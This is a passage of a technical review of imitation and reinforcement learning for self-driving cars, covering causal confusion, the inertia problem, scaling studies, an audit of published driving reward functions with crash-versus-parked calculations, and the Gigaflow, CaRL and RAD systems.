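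| Altered paths and penalties, with copying switched off for half the examples | Hit it in 10% of trials | Always recovered |

All five versions handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following. The altered paths made recovery possible, but adding a collision penalty did not stop the car from hitting the parked vehicle. The car avoided it more often only when training removed the copying objective from some examples, so that it didn't compete with the penalty. The simulator put the parked car directly into the policy's input, so a missed detection can't explain these failures.

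The final version did worse than the version with half the weight on copying when it came up behind a slow car at high relative speed. It twice tried to go around the car and grazed the edge of the road. Twenty trials are also too few to measure small differences. The final version went on to drive a real car through turns and stop signs, though Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. Although it drove much better than the plain copier, it matched recorded human paths less closely.

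### Causal confusion and the brake light

ChauffeurNet's stop-sign problem is an example of causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to drive from video. The first network's video includes the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the second's has the dashboard masked. Both networks predict the recorded driver's actions well, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. It drives badly on the road because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

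A policy that makes this mistake can still score well in training. Suppose the driver brakes in 5% of video frames, in stretches of 20, and the brake light follows the pedal by one frame. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on makes one error at the start of each stretch and one just after it ends, so it agrees with the driver in 99.5% of frames, compared with 95% for a policy that never brakes. On the road, the light is off at the start, so the policy doesn't brake, and because it doesn't brake, the light never comes on.

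*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) uses probabilities to express the difference. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. If somebody switched the light on by hand, the driver would brake with only the ordinary, much lower probability P(brake), because the light does not influence the driver. Behaviour cloning learns the first probability, even though safe driving depends on the second. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause, which makes the driver brake and thereby turns on the light.

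More information can therefore make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues compared driving policies with and without a record of the car's past path in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The policy with the record predicted unseen human driving better, but it drove only a little over half as far. It also averaged 2.9 interventions and 6.5 collisions, compared with 1.3 and 3.4 for the policy without the record. These results are consistent with causal confusion but don't prove it, because the collision counts varied widely and Wang and colleagues had not traced the failures to that cause.

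De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can drive with any combination of its inputs hidden, then finding out which combination works. The policy can try several combinations and keep the one that earns the highest return, or an expert can choose the right action in the situations where the combinations lead to the most different actions. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten inputs. In experiments on simple control tasks and Atari games, this worked better than randomly hiding inputs that reveal past actions, which is close to what ChauffeurNet did. Naumann and colleagues simply gave their network no history.

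### Cars that stop and never restart

Even the car's current speed can mislead a policy. The policy needs the speed as an input because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. But in recordings, a stationary car is almost always still stationary a moment later, so the policy can learn to stay stopped whenever the speed is zero. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the system records ten frames per second, only one of about 300 frames shows the policy when to pull away.

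Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that policies trained by imitation often stopped and did not start again, which they called the inertia problem. Their network drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and was trained to copy a program that had exact knowledge of the scene. It steered and braked directly from a camera image, the car's speed and a route command. They counted a failure as inertia when the car did not try to move for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

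The researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of trips that ended in inertia rose with the number of hours. The 10-hour policies performed best in most conditions. According to the researchers, the extra hours added ordinary driving faster than variety. But all the data came from one programmed driver in one simulated town, so policies trained on fleet data from many cities might not show the same decline.

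Training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, as well as choose an action, was a partial remedy. It encouraged the network to use visual evidence of motion, such as open road or a green light, and to rely less on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, the share of trips completed rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still stopped and never started again.

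Codevilla and colleagues also trained two copies of the network, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. One copy often ran into other vehicles. The other crashed less but stopped a lot, even when there was no danger, and ran out of time. An investigator who saw only their driving might conclude that the designers had given them different objectives.

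### Adding a reward to imitation

Reinforcement learning can tell a policy directly that collisions are bad. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined it with imitation in a planner that received the recorded output of a Waymo car's perception system. Their data covered more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into 6.4 million ten-second training segments. Training maximized

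E[Σ γᵗ R] + λ × E[log π(a | s)]

The first term is the expected return from the policy's own simulated driving, where γ gives later rewards slightly less weight. The second is the copying objective from behaviour cloning, weighted by λ.

The reward R covered only safety. It was zero while the car stayed at least a metre from other vehicles and at least a metre inside the edge of the road. The penalty for getting closer rose to 1 at contact with another vehicle, or to 1 at the road edge and 2 a metre beyond it. The policy had to learn everything else, including lane choice and traffic rules, by imitation.

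To find hard cases, the researchers used a classifier that estimated whether a Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash in a segment. Each policy trained on the hardest 10% of scenarios, and the table shows the share of test segments in which it then collided or left the road. Progress is the distance the policy covered along the route compared with the human driver's.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Progress, all scenarios |
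|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation trained by driving in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper's main result is that the combined method had 38% fewer failures than the stronger form of imitation, which lets the policy drive in simulation and rewards whole drives that resemble human ones. It had 55% fewer failures than plain behaviour cloning. On the full range of scenarios, however, the combined policy failed slightly more often than the stronger imitator and covered less ground. Its reward had no term for progress. The researchers found that adding a small progress term made the car cover much more ground with little loss of safety, while a large one made it less safe.

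Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of each policy by cause. The combined policy went off the road in two of its failures and clipped objects in eight, compared with eight and 16 for the stronger imitator. But in 15 of the combined policy's failures, compared with six of the imitator's, another road user hit the car after it had left the recorded path. The other cars in this simulator replayed their recorded movements and could not brake, so some of those crashes might not happen on a real street. The combined policy also crashed seven times after encroaching on another lane, which the imitator never did in the sample.

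### Larger datasets and networks

Since 2025, two large studies have measured how imitation improves with scale, but their results on driving performance conflict. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. The team trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, which are a network's adjustable numbers. Each network received objects and lanes from a perception system and predicted how several road users would move.

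Each tenfold increase in computation cut prediction error by a similar proportion, roughly following a power law. The best use of ten times more computation was a network about 4.3 times larger, trained on about 2.8 times more examples. The improvement slowed somewhat at the highest levels of computation, perhaps because the networks were approaching the limit of how predictable traffic is. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that information lost between perception and the planner also contributes to the slowdown.

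They then gave the networks a route and let them drive in 30-second simulations, where failures also fell with scale. A run failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so a car that never restarted would probably count as a failure. The policies did not purely copy human driving in these runs, because at each step the software sampled 128 possible paths and chose one close to the others, with a bonus for progress that the researchers tuned separately for each network.

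Naumann and colleagues at NVIDIA got a different result with an end-to-end network that turned camera images into a three-second path. Its error against recorded paths kept falling as the data grew from 16 to 8,192 hours. In simulated highway driving with little traffic, however, the distance it drove between departures from the road improved only up to 256 hours of data, then levelled off at around one kilometre, or 36 seconds at 100 km/h. Enlarging the planning component or altering the training images did not raise this limit. The researchers attribute the limit partly to differences between the situations in the human driving data and those the policy encounters when it drives, the problem that Ross and Bagnell had analysed.

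Baniodeh and colleagues attribute their better result to a simple design and to changing only scale. That can't be the whole explanation, since the NVIDIA network was also simple. Waymo's networks had far more data and didn't have to interpret simulated camera images, which may differ from real ones. Test length may also matter. At the average speed of the Waymo recordings, about 12.5 mph, a car covers less than 200 metres in 30 seconds, so a policy that left the road once per kilometre would complete most such runs without leaving it. Neither study tested separately for causal confusion.

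Each further improvement also takes much more driving data. Naumann and colleagues estimated that cutting their final path error by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data, a 3% cut about 29,000 and a 5% cut about 273,000. A larger image network needed less data, matching the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours instead of 8,192.

Choosing which driving data to add may help more than adding data at random. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios worked better than random sampling. Lu and colleagues found a similar benefit in their San Francisco experiments, up to a limit. Behaviour cloning failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenarios after training on all 6.4 million segments, but in only 5.79% after training on the hardest tenth, about 400,000 segments. Failures rose again to 7.66% after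 training on only the hardest hundredth, about 40,000 segments, and the resulting policy drove worse on ordinary scenarios than the other two.

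## An audit of published reward functions for driving

Lu and colleagues could keep their reward short because their policy learned everything except safety from imitation. A designer who uses only reinforcement learning also has to put the rest of good driving into the reward. Knox and colleagues at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI audited how well researchers had done this. They posted the audit in 2021 and revised it in 2022.

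Knox and colleagues sampled 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected autonomous-driving venues. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study and wrote to the researchers for details the papers had left out. In their main calculations, they worked out on paper what return each reward function would give to a described drive. These calculations don't involve sensors or perception, so the flaws they revealed lie in the objective.

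### The eight checks

A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning that it might.

| Check | How a reward fails it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | It rewards a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | It gives the higher return to a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 failed |
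| Risk tolerance | Driving still beats parking at a crash rate that people would reject | 9 of 9 failed |
| Learnable loophole | Trained policies misbehave in a way that raises their return | One mild case |
| Missing outcome | It leaves out something that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant outcome | Two terms measure the same thing, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
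| Trial and error | Designers adjusted it until the policy behaved | All 8 teams who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discounting, time step or conditions for ending a drive | 9 of 10 |

The best-known example of a reward loophole is a policy that drives in circles to collect a progress reward repeatedly. Knox and colleagues found no loophole this obvious in the driving papers, perhaps because trial and error would have exposed it. The one case they found was in a racing game, where the reward fell with distance from the middle of the track and the cars stayed in the middle instead of taking the fastest line. To test for a loophole, a designer can calculate the return of a drive that includes bad behaviour, then edit out that behaviour and recalculate. If the return drops, the reward was encouraging the behaviour. DeepMind (2020) also attributes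 such behaviour to a misspecified task, not to the learning algorithm.

All eight teams that described their design process had written a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive and changed the weights or terms. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that this is tempting because a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise may be exactly right but is hard to learn from. However, a tuned reward may suit only the algorithm, simulator and length of training used to tune it. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers usually train the final policy for longer than the ones they used for tuning, which alone could change its behaviour. They accept trial and error when watching the car changes the designer's idea of good driving, or when the tuning affects only a separate shaping term.

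### Rewards for how to drive

Reward shaping adds reward for behaviour that usually goes with good results, to guide a policy before it has ever reached a destination. In the audited papers, shaping included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead and having the turn signal on. Shaping can discourage good driving, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a swerving driver. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none of them separated it from the true reward.

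A safer form of shaping exists. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give the standard formula:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is a potential, a number that the designer assigns to each situation, and s and s′ are the situations before and after the step. Suppose Φ is minus the number of metres left to the destination, and γ is 1. Each metre closer to the destination adds 1 and each metre farther away subtracts 1, so driving in a full circle no longer earns anything.

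Over a whole drive, the added rewards sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. On a 1,000-metre route, a car that crashes after 500 metres would therefore collect 500 from the shaping, and a parked car would collect nothing. To prevent this, the designer has to give every ending the same potential, so that the shaping adds the same total to every drive. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this kind of shaping preserves the ranking of drives when the drives share the same starting conditions and never end.

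### A crash halfway compared with staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with leaving the car parked. They assumed that any sensible group of people would prefer the parked car. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten reward functions, and the tenth came from a task in which collisions could not happen.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
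|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, CARLA launch paper | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Simulated roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving from a camera, after imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway driving with overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City driving with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
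| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The first seven rewards give the crash a higher return than the parked car. For the crowd task, the paper's appendix gives a crash return of −515.71, but its formula and final result both imply the −2,342 shown here.

Some collision penalties were tiny compared with the other reward terms. The camera-based policy earned 60 points for every tenth of a second at 60 km/h and lost 100 for hitting a pedestrian, so it could make up the penalty in less than two-tenths of a second at that speed. In the CARLA reward, as Knox and colleagues describe it, total collision damage subtracted 0.00002 points and each metre of progress earned 1, so a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress offset the damage penalty.

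The racing reward had no collision term, and Knox and colleagues warn against judging it by road standards. Excluding that reward, six of the remaining eight fail. The returns also depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but most of the gaps are large enough to remain under different assumptions.

All nine rewards give the highest return to a successful trip, so on a clear road a well-trained policy can earn more by finishing the trip than by crashing. The wrong order matters when safety and progress conflict. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car that hits an obstacle because the penalties for waiting behind it would add up to more than the penalty for a collision. The roundabout reward could produce this behavior because it deducts 1 point per second of waiting but only 10 points for a collision, which ends the drive. A car stuck with 50 seconds left would lose fewer points by hitting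 the obstacle.

### Calculating the risk that a reward tolerates

The two rewards that passed the second check failed the third, which asks how often a car could crash before parking becomes the better choice. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a successful 10 km trip returns 100, staying parked returns 0 and a crash halfway returns −1,000. Ten successes cancel out one crash, so p is 10/11, or about 91%. The crashed car also covered half a trip, so the distance per collision at this indifference point is

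(10 + 0.5) × 10 km = 105 km

A policy that crashes once every 200 km would therefore score better than a parked car. According to national figures, the average US vehicle was in a police-reported crash about once every 490,000 km in 2022. To put the indifference point at 500,000 km, it would have to take about 50,000 successful trips to offset one crash, so the crash return would have to be about −5 million.

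Knox and colleagues calculated indifference points of 0.11 km per collision for the junction reward and 1.02 km for the crowd reward. They also estimated the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would score higher than parking for a policy that crashed up to 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

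The estimate for the teenager is rough, but it could be wrong by a factor of 100 without changing the result. A more serious limitation is that an indifference point describes the reward, not the policy trained on it. If a car can avoid collisions without losing much progress, training may produce a policy whose crash rate is far below the indifference point. Most of the eight papers with shaped rewards also didn't report returns, so readers can't tell whether a policy crashed often because its reward was bad or because training failed to optimize a good one.

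### Why designers keep the collision penalty small

Researchers have a practical reason to use small crash penalties. Suppose an untrained policy crashes on one trip in 20. With a crash return of −1,000, it averages 45 points per trip, so driving scores better than staying parked and the policy keeps practising. With a crash return of −5 million, it averages about −250,000, so it would learn to stay parked and never improve its driving.

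Knox and colleagues reply that such a policy would have correctly learned that it isn't safe enough to drive. They suggest setting the true collision penalty at the level people want, then helping the policy learn by other means. Designers could start with a policy that already drives fairly well. They could also begin with a small collision penalty as temporary shaping, defined separately from the true reward, and raise it to the full amount as the policy improves.

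The audit proposes this schedule but doesn't test it. A policy near the 500,000 km indifference point crashes about once in 50,000 trips, so most batches of training drives would contain no crash to learn from. However, some later policies have learned to drive well in simulation with only a few reward terms, which suggests that heavy shaping isn't always necessary.

### Whose interests count, and in what unit

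A reward function also determines whose interests the car serves. Besides passengers and other road users, Knox and colleagues name taxi companies, nearby residents and research funders. The right balance between these groups' interests may differ between regions and even between trips by the same car. Knox and colleagues found no established way to measure how well a reward function serves a given group.

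Even progress for one passenger is hard to define. Suppose one service always drops its passengers off halfway to their destinations, and another cancels half its trips but completes the rest. Both achieve 50% progress on average, but most commuters would choose the second. Breaking the law is also hard to score, because the consequences include fines, hours in court and possibly prison.

Knox and colleagues propose pricing every outcome, so that the reward is the expected net gain or loss to everyone affected. Governments already price some outcomes. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which means that a one-in-100-million chance of a death costs about 12 cents. Overtaking that adds this much danger would then be a mistake if it saved the passenger only 5 cents' worth of time. Prices would replace arbitrary weights, but somebody would still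 have to decide the price of frightening a cyclist. Abouelazm and colleagues found that driving rewards ignored even ordinary costs such as fuel.

Recent work on personalized driving lets passengers make some of these choices. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) keeps a fixed core reward for safe driving and lets the user set weights between 0 and 1 for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. In *Drive My Way* (2026), software turns a passenger's instructions into reward settings, which experts then review. Aggressive driving also affects people outside the car, who cannot set the weights and depend on the designers to protect them.

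### Turning the preference check into a score

Three years after the first version of the audit, Abouelazm and colleagues found that most driving rewards still added their terms together and that none adjusted to the driving context. The only method they found for validating a reward was Knox and colleagues' list, which they considered hard to apply by hand. They suggested ranked rules as one alternative to weights.

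Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, proposes automating part of the work with a model checker, which searches a mathematical model of the car and its surroundings before training begins. The search can show that the sensors are too inaccurate or that no safe route exists for the policy to find. This catches errors in how the designers set up the problem, but it can't show whether people agree with how the reward ranks drives.

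Muslimani and colleagues, with Knox as a co-author, turned the comparison of preferences into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of drives, and the reward ranks the same pairs by return. If P pairs agree, Q disagree and there are no ties, the score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. In a study with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, those who saw the score were more likely to choose a reward that trained a good policy.

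The score counts every disagreement equally. A person would rank the three drives in the audit as success, parked, crash. The seven rewards that failed the second check reverse the last two, so each matches the person's ranking on two pairs out of three and scores +0.33. The junction and crowd rewards score a perfect 1 even though they tolerate a crash every kilometre or less. The method can detect that flaw only if someone includes comparisons that involve risk, such as whether to stay parked or accept a 10% chance of a crash.

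### Rewards learned from preferences

Instead of checking a reward against people's preferences, researchers can train one to match them. The usual method assumes that a person prefers drive 1 to drive 2 with probability

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G₁ − G₂)))

Training then adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. This method works poorly for setting a collision penalty. If the return for a successful drive is 10 higher than for a crash, the formula already gives a 99.995% chance that people prefer the successful drive. Widening the gap to 5 million barely improves the fit, so ordinary comparisons can't determine how large the penalty should be.

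Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested learned rewards in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*. They labelled 118 pairs of drives from aggressive to timid, using measures such as collisions and time off the track, and trained only the weights for overtaking and collisions. Training on timid preferences raised the collision weight from the game's default of 0.5 to 2.4, while training on aggressive preferences cut it to almost zero. The near-zero weight is consistent with the aggressive labels, which shows that a reward can closely match its raters' preferences and still almost remove the penalty for hitting other cars.

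Road-driving researchers often combine learning from preferences with other objectives. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps an imitation term while tuning driving style, so that the policy doesn't lose its original abilities. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) first trains a planner on human driving and scores from hand-written rules, then on paths labelled as desirable or undesirable. It reports that preference training alone tends to be unstable. A planner trained this way can still inherit mistakes from the rule-based scores.

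Knox and colleagues call blind trust in learned rewards unacceptable for driving and recommend running their checks on learned rewards too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* suggests treating learned rewards as aids to training rather than as specifications to optimize.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward code. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to write rewards for winning races with good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten rewards, the researchers trained policies on five of them, and a second model that could interpret video picked the best policy. One of the researchers then commented on that policy's driving, and the language model revised the reward.

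A final policy counted as valid if it spent no more time in contact with other cars or off the course than the worst of five policies trained on an expert-written reward. All ten runs produced a valid policy when the researcher wrote the comments, but only three did when a language model wrote them. The limit on time off the course was necessary because some policies had learned to take illegal shortcuts, the kind of loophole the fourth check tests for.

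The system also used the alignment score to discard bad rewards before training, but the score predicted success reliably only after about 100 comparisons. Each run collected at most 40, so Ma and colleagues concluded that the filter had probably contributed little. The video model's choices agreed with those of human experts 74% of the time, compared with 79% agreement among the experts.

Other work suggests that a single machine-written reward deserves little trust. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average candidate failed and that finding a good one took many runs. For road driving, *DriveMind* (2025) describes Revolve, a system that tests machine-written rewards on a small set of human-annotated drives. The paper warns that the chosen code may overfit to those drives, much as hand-tuned rewards can overfit to one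 simulator.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares rewards written by experts with those written by language models and vision-language models. One of the expert rewards is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It correctly ranks a parked car above a crash, and its indifference point is infinitely strict, because any chance of a collision makes driving worse than parking. But a successful trip also scores 0, so the reward gives the car no incentive to drive. The fifth check, for missing outcomes, would detect this.

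## Policies trained in simulation on simple rewards

Most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues audited contained hints about how to drive, which are usually defended on the grounds that a policy can't learn without them. Three systems from 2025 are relevant to that claim. Apple's Gigaflow learned in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself. CaRL, from the University of Tübingen, was rewarded for little except progress along its route. RAD, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Horizon Robotics, learned from camera images and received only penalties. All three did well, but only in simulation.

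### Gigaflow and traffic made of copies

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, filled simulated towns with up to 150 road users each and used one network to control them all. The policy learned through self-play, which means it practised against itself, so the traffic around it improved as it did. The training used no human driving. Each road user started at a random spot and had to reach a random destination, sometimes through intermediate points.

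The reward is the sum of nine terms. A road user gains reward by reaching its waypoints and destination, making forward progress, and staying centred in its lane and parallel to it. It loses reward by colliding (more at high speed), leaving the road, accelerating harshly, reversing, or crossing a stop line at a red light. It also loses a small amount for every time step in which it is moving.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, but its lane, speed and reversing terms are the kind of shaping the audit criticised. Unusually, the simulator draws new weights for these terms for every road user at the start of each episode and gives them to the network as an input. A low collision weight produces an aggressive driver, and a few combinations produce cars that drive against the traffic. Each road user receives only its own weights, so it has to drive among others whose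 weights it doesn't know. The simulator also makes up to 5% of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

Someone still has to choose the weights when the policy is deployed, and a low red-light weight makes the car more likely to run red lights.

The designers dealt with another weakness of the objective by changing the simulator. Training discounts later rewards, so waiting at a red light lowers the value of everything beyond it. If V is the return still to come and γ is the discount per step, waiting n steps costs

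V × (1 − γⁿ)

and running the light pays whenever this exceeds the red-light penalty. With an illustrative γ of 0.99 and Gigaflow's steps of 0.3 seconds, a 10-second wait costs 28% of V and a one-minute wait costs 87%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues capped red lights at 10 seconds during training, so that a road user with a high red-light weight never gained by running one. The trained policy also waited at the longer lights in the benchmarks. The researchers put this down to its reacting only to the current scene.

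The sheer amount of simulated driving made up for much of what the designers left out. Gigaflow simulated 7.2 million km of driving per hour, and a full training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At this rate, even cars that crashed once per 500,000 km would supply about 14 crashes an hour to learn from. The software discarded the roughly 80% of steps in which the action turned out neither much better nor much worse than expected. Some skills appeared late. For example, when an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one, every car got through reliably only after about 90 million km of training.

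Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested a single policy on three benchmarks without training it on recordings from any of them. It scored 94.7 on CARLA routes, compared with 88.3 for the best earlier system. On nuPlan and Waymax, which rebuild short scenes from real drives, it scored 93.8 and 99.16, compared with 92.2 and 94.3. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, of which the researchers judged only five avoidable. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision already under way.

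Two of these tests were more familiar to the policy than they sound. Gigaflow had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRL* that the policy's route on Waymax came from the human driver's recorded path, which can reveal the lane the human chose.

In a separate test, Gigaflow's cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared this with the US figure of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. But every car in the test was a copy of the same policy, with weights that favoured safety. The result is good evidence that these copies can share a road with one another, but only weakly indicates how one would drive among people.

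### CaRL and the reward for finishing the route

CaRL's reward for each step is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car covered in that step, so a whole drive can earn at most 100. Each p is 1 while the car follows a soft rule, such as the speed limit, and lower when it breaks the rule. A collision or other major infraction ends the drive, so the car earns nothing for the rest of the route. T is an extra penalty, equal to 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise.

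Jaeger and colleagues compared this with the reward of Roach, an earlier CARLA planner. Roach rewards the car at every step for being close to the speed, position and direction that hand-written rules recommend. A car standing at a red light matches the recommended speed exactly, so it keeps receiving reward. Some Roach policies therefore learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red, because CARLA's lights are red most of the time. In many training runs, the policies eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached green lights.

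Larger mini-batches also affected driving scores differently depending on the reward. All three systems were trained with PPO, an algorithm that collects driving experience, divides it into mini-batches and adjusts the network after each one. Larger mini-batches let developers spread the work over more simulators. The table shows the average driving score, out of 100, on the CARLA route set longest6 v2.

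| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the Roach policy stood still on many routes. A stationary car keeps its position and direction rewards and loses only the speed reward. A car that has learned to accelerate but not to steer soon loses the position and direction rewards, so the first attempts at driving score worse than standing still. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that large mini-batches reduce the random variation that would otherwise help a policy escape this local optimum.

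This collapse probably had more to do with Roach's particular reward than with adding terms together. Gigaflow's reward is also a sum with shaped terms, and its policy trained well with batches of 256,000, although Gigaflow used random reward weights and far more data.

The main advantage of CaRL's simple reward was that it allowed training to scale. With it, CaRL could train on 300 million steps with mini-batches of 16,384, and its score rose to 64. The original Roach scored 22, an imitation planner 62 and a planner with hand-written rules 73. CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach reflects both the reward and 30 times more experience. In the smaller experiment, where each reward had its better mini-batch size, the simple reward led by only 38 to 34, and scores varied by several points between training runs.

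CaRL also came close to the best planners on nuPlan, where the other cars either replay their recorded movements or follow simple rules that let them react.

| Planner | Method | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | Replay | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL, 500 million steps | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
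| CaRL, best version, 1 billion steps | Reinforcement learning | – | 93.1 |
| Gigaflow, about 1 trillion steps | Reinforcement learning | – | 93.8 |

For nuPlan, the researchers had to add another term to the reward, a small bonus for every moment the scene continued. nuPlan scenes last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, and without the bonus, a car that had finished would have had no further progress to lose by crashing.

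CaRL's published reward formula fails the audit's comparison of a crash with a parked car, because a crash halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car earns 0. With 2% of the route left, a crash earns only 3 points less than finishing. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty T small so that an untrained policy wouldn't lose reward by starting to drive. The trained policy still hit other vehicles only about a seventh as often as Roach did, since a car that avoids a crash can usually go on to earn the reward for the rest of the route. The low penalty would matter more when the car can't continue, for instance behind a vehicle that blocks the only lane.

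### RAD and scenes rebuilt from real drives

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that drives from camera images. They picked 4,305 risky clips in dense traffic from 2,000 hours of human driving and rebuilt each as a three-dimensional scene. Their method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a place as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that software can draw from new viewpoints, so the simulated car can leave the recorded path and still receive realistic images. They trained the policy in 3,968 of the scenes and tested it in the other 337.

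The policy first learned to find lanes and road users in labelled recordings, then to copy human drivers. Training then alternated between reinforcement learning and more imitation. The reward consists of penalties for hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the human driver's path, and deviating too far from the human driver's heading. Any of these events also ends the run.

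Two of the penalties are forms of imitation, and no term rewards progress. A car that stands still is not penalized for leaving the human's path, because the penalty depends on the distance to the nearest point on that path. Jaeger and colleagues raise a similar objection to the safety-only reward that Lu and colleagues combined with imitation: in traffic that could react, the best policy under that reward alone would be to stay parked. Both systems therefore rely on imitation to make the car move.

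| Training after the first imitation stage | Collision ratio |
|---|---|
| More imitation only | 0.229 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.143 |
| Four reinforcement steps per imitation step | 0.089 |
| The same mixture, without the penalty for hitting moving road users | 0.238 |
| The same mixture, without the extra training objectives | 0.249 |

RAD collided in about 30 of the 337 test scenes (a ratio of 0.089), 61% fewer than the roughly 77 for its imitation-only version (0.229). Gao and colleagues report a threefold reduction in collisions relative to VADv2, an earlier imitation-trained system that scored 0.270.

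The extra training objectives in the last row guide the policy toward actions that avoid each penalty. They make braking more likely if the car hits something ahead, and steering right more likely if there is an obstacle on its left. Without them, the mixture did slightly worse than imitation alone, so RAD needed a good deal of separate guidance to learn from its short reward. None of the nine measures Gao and colleagues report covers how far or how fast the car travelled, so slower driving could account for part of the improvement.

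### What each simulator leaves out

| System | What the policy received | Other traffic in training | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | Positions, sizes and speeds taken from the simulator, with some noise | Copies of the policy | Camera images, objects hidden behind others |
| CaRL | An exact map-like picture of the scene | Scripted, replayed or rule-following cars | Sensors, fast highway driving, most kinds of hazard |
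| RAD | Reconstructed camera images | Recorded movements that never change | Reactions to the car, realistic pedestrians, low light |

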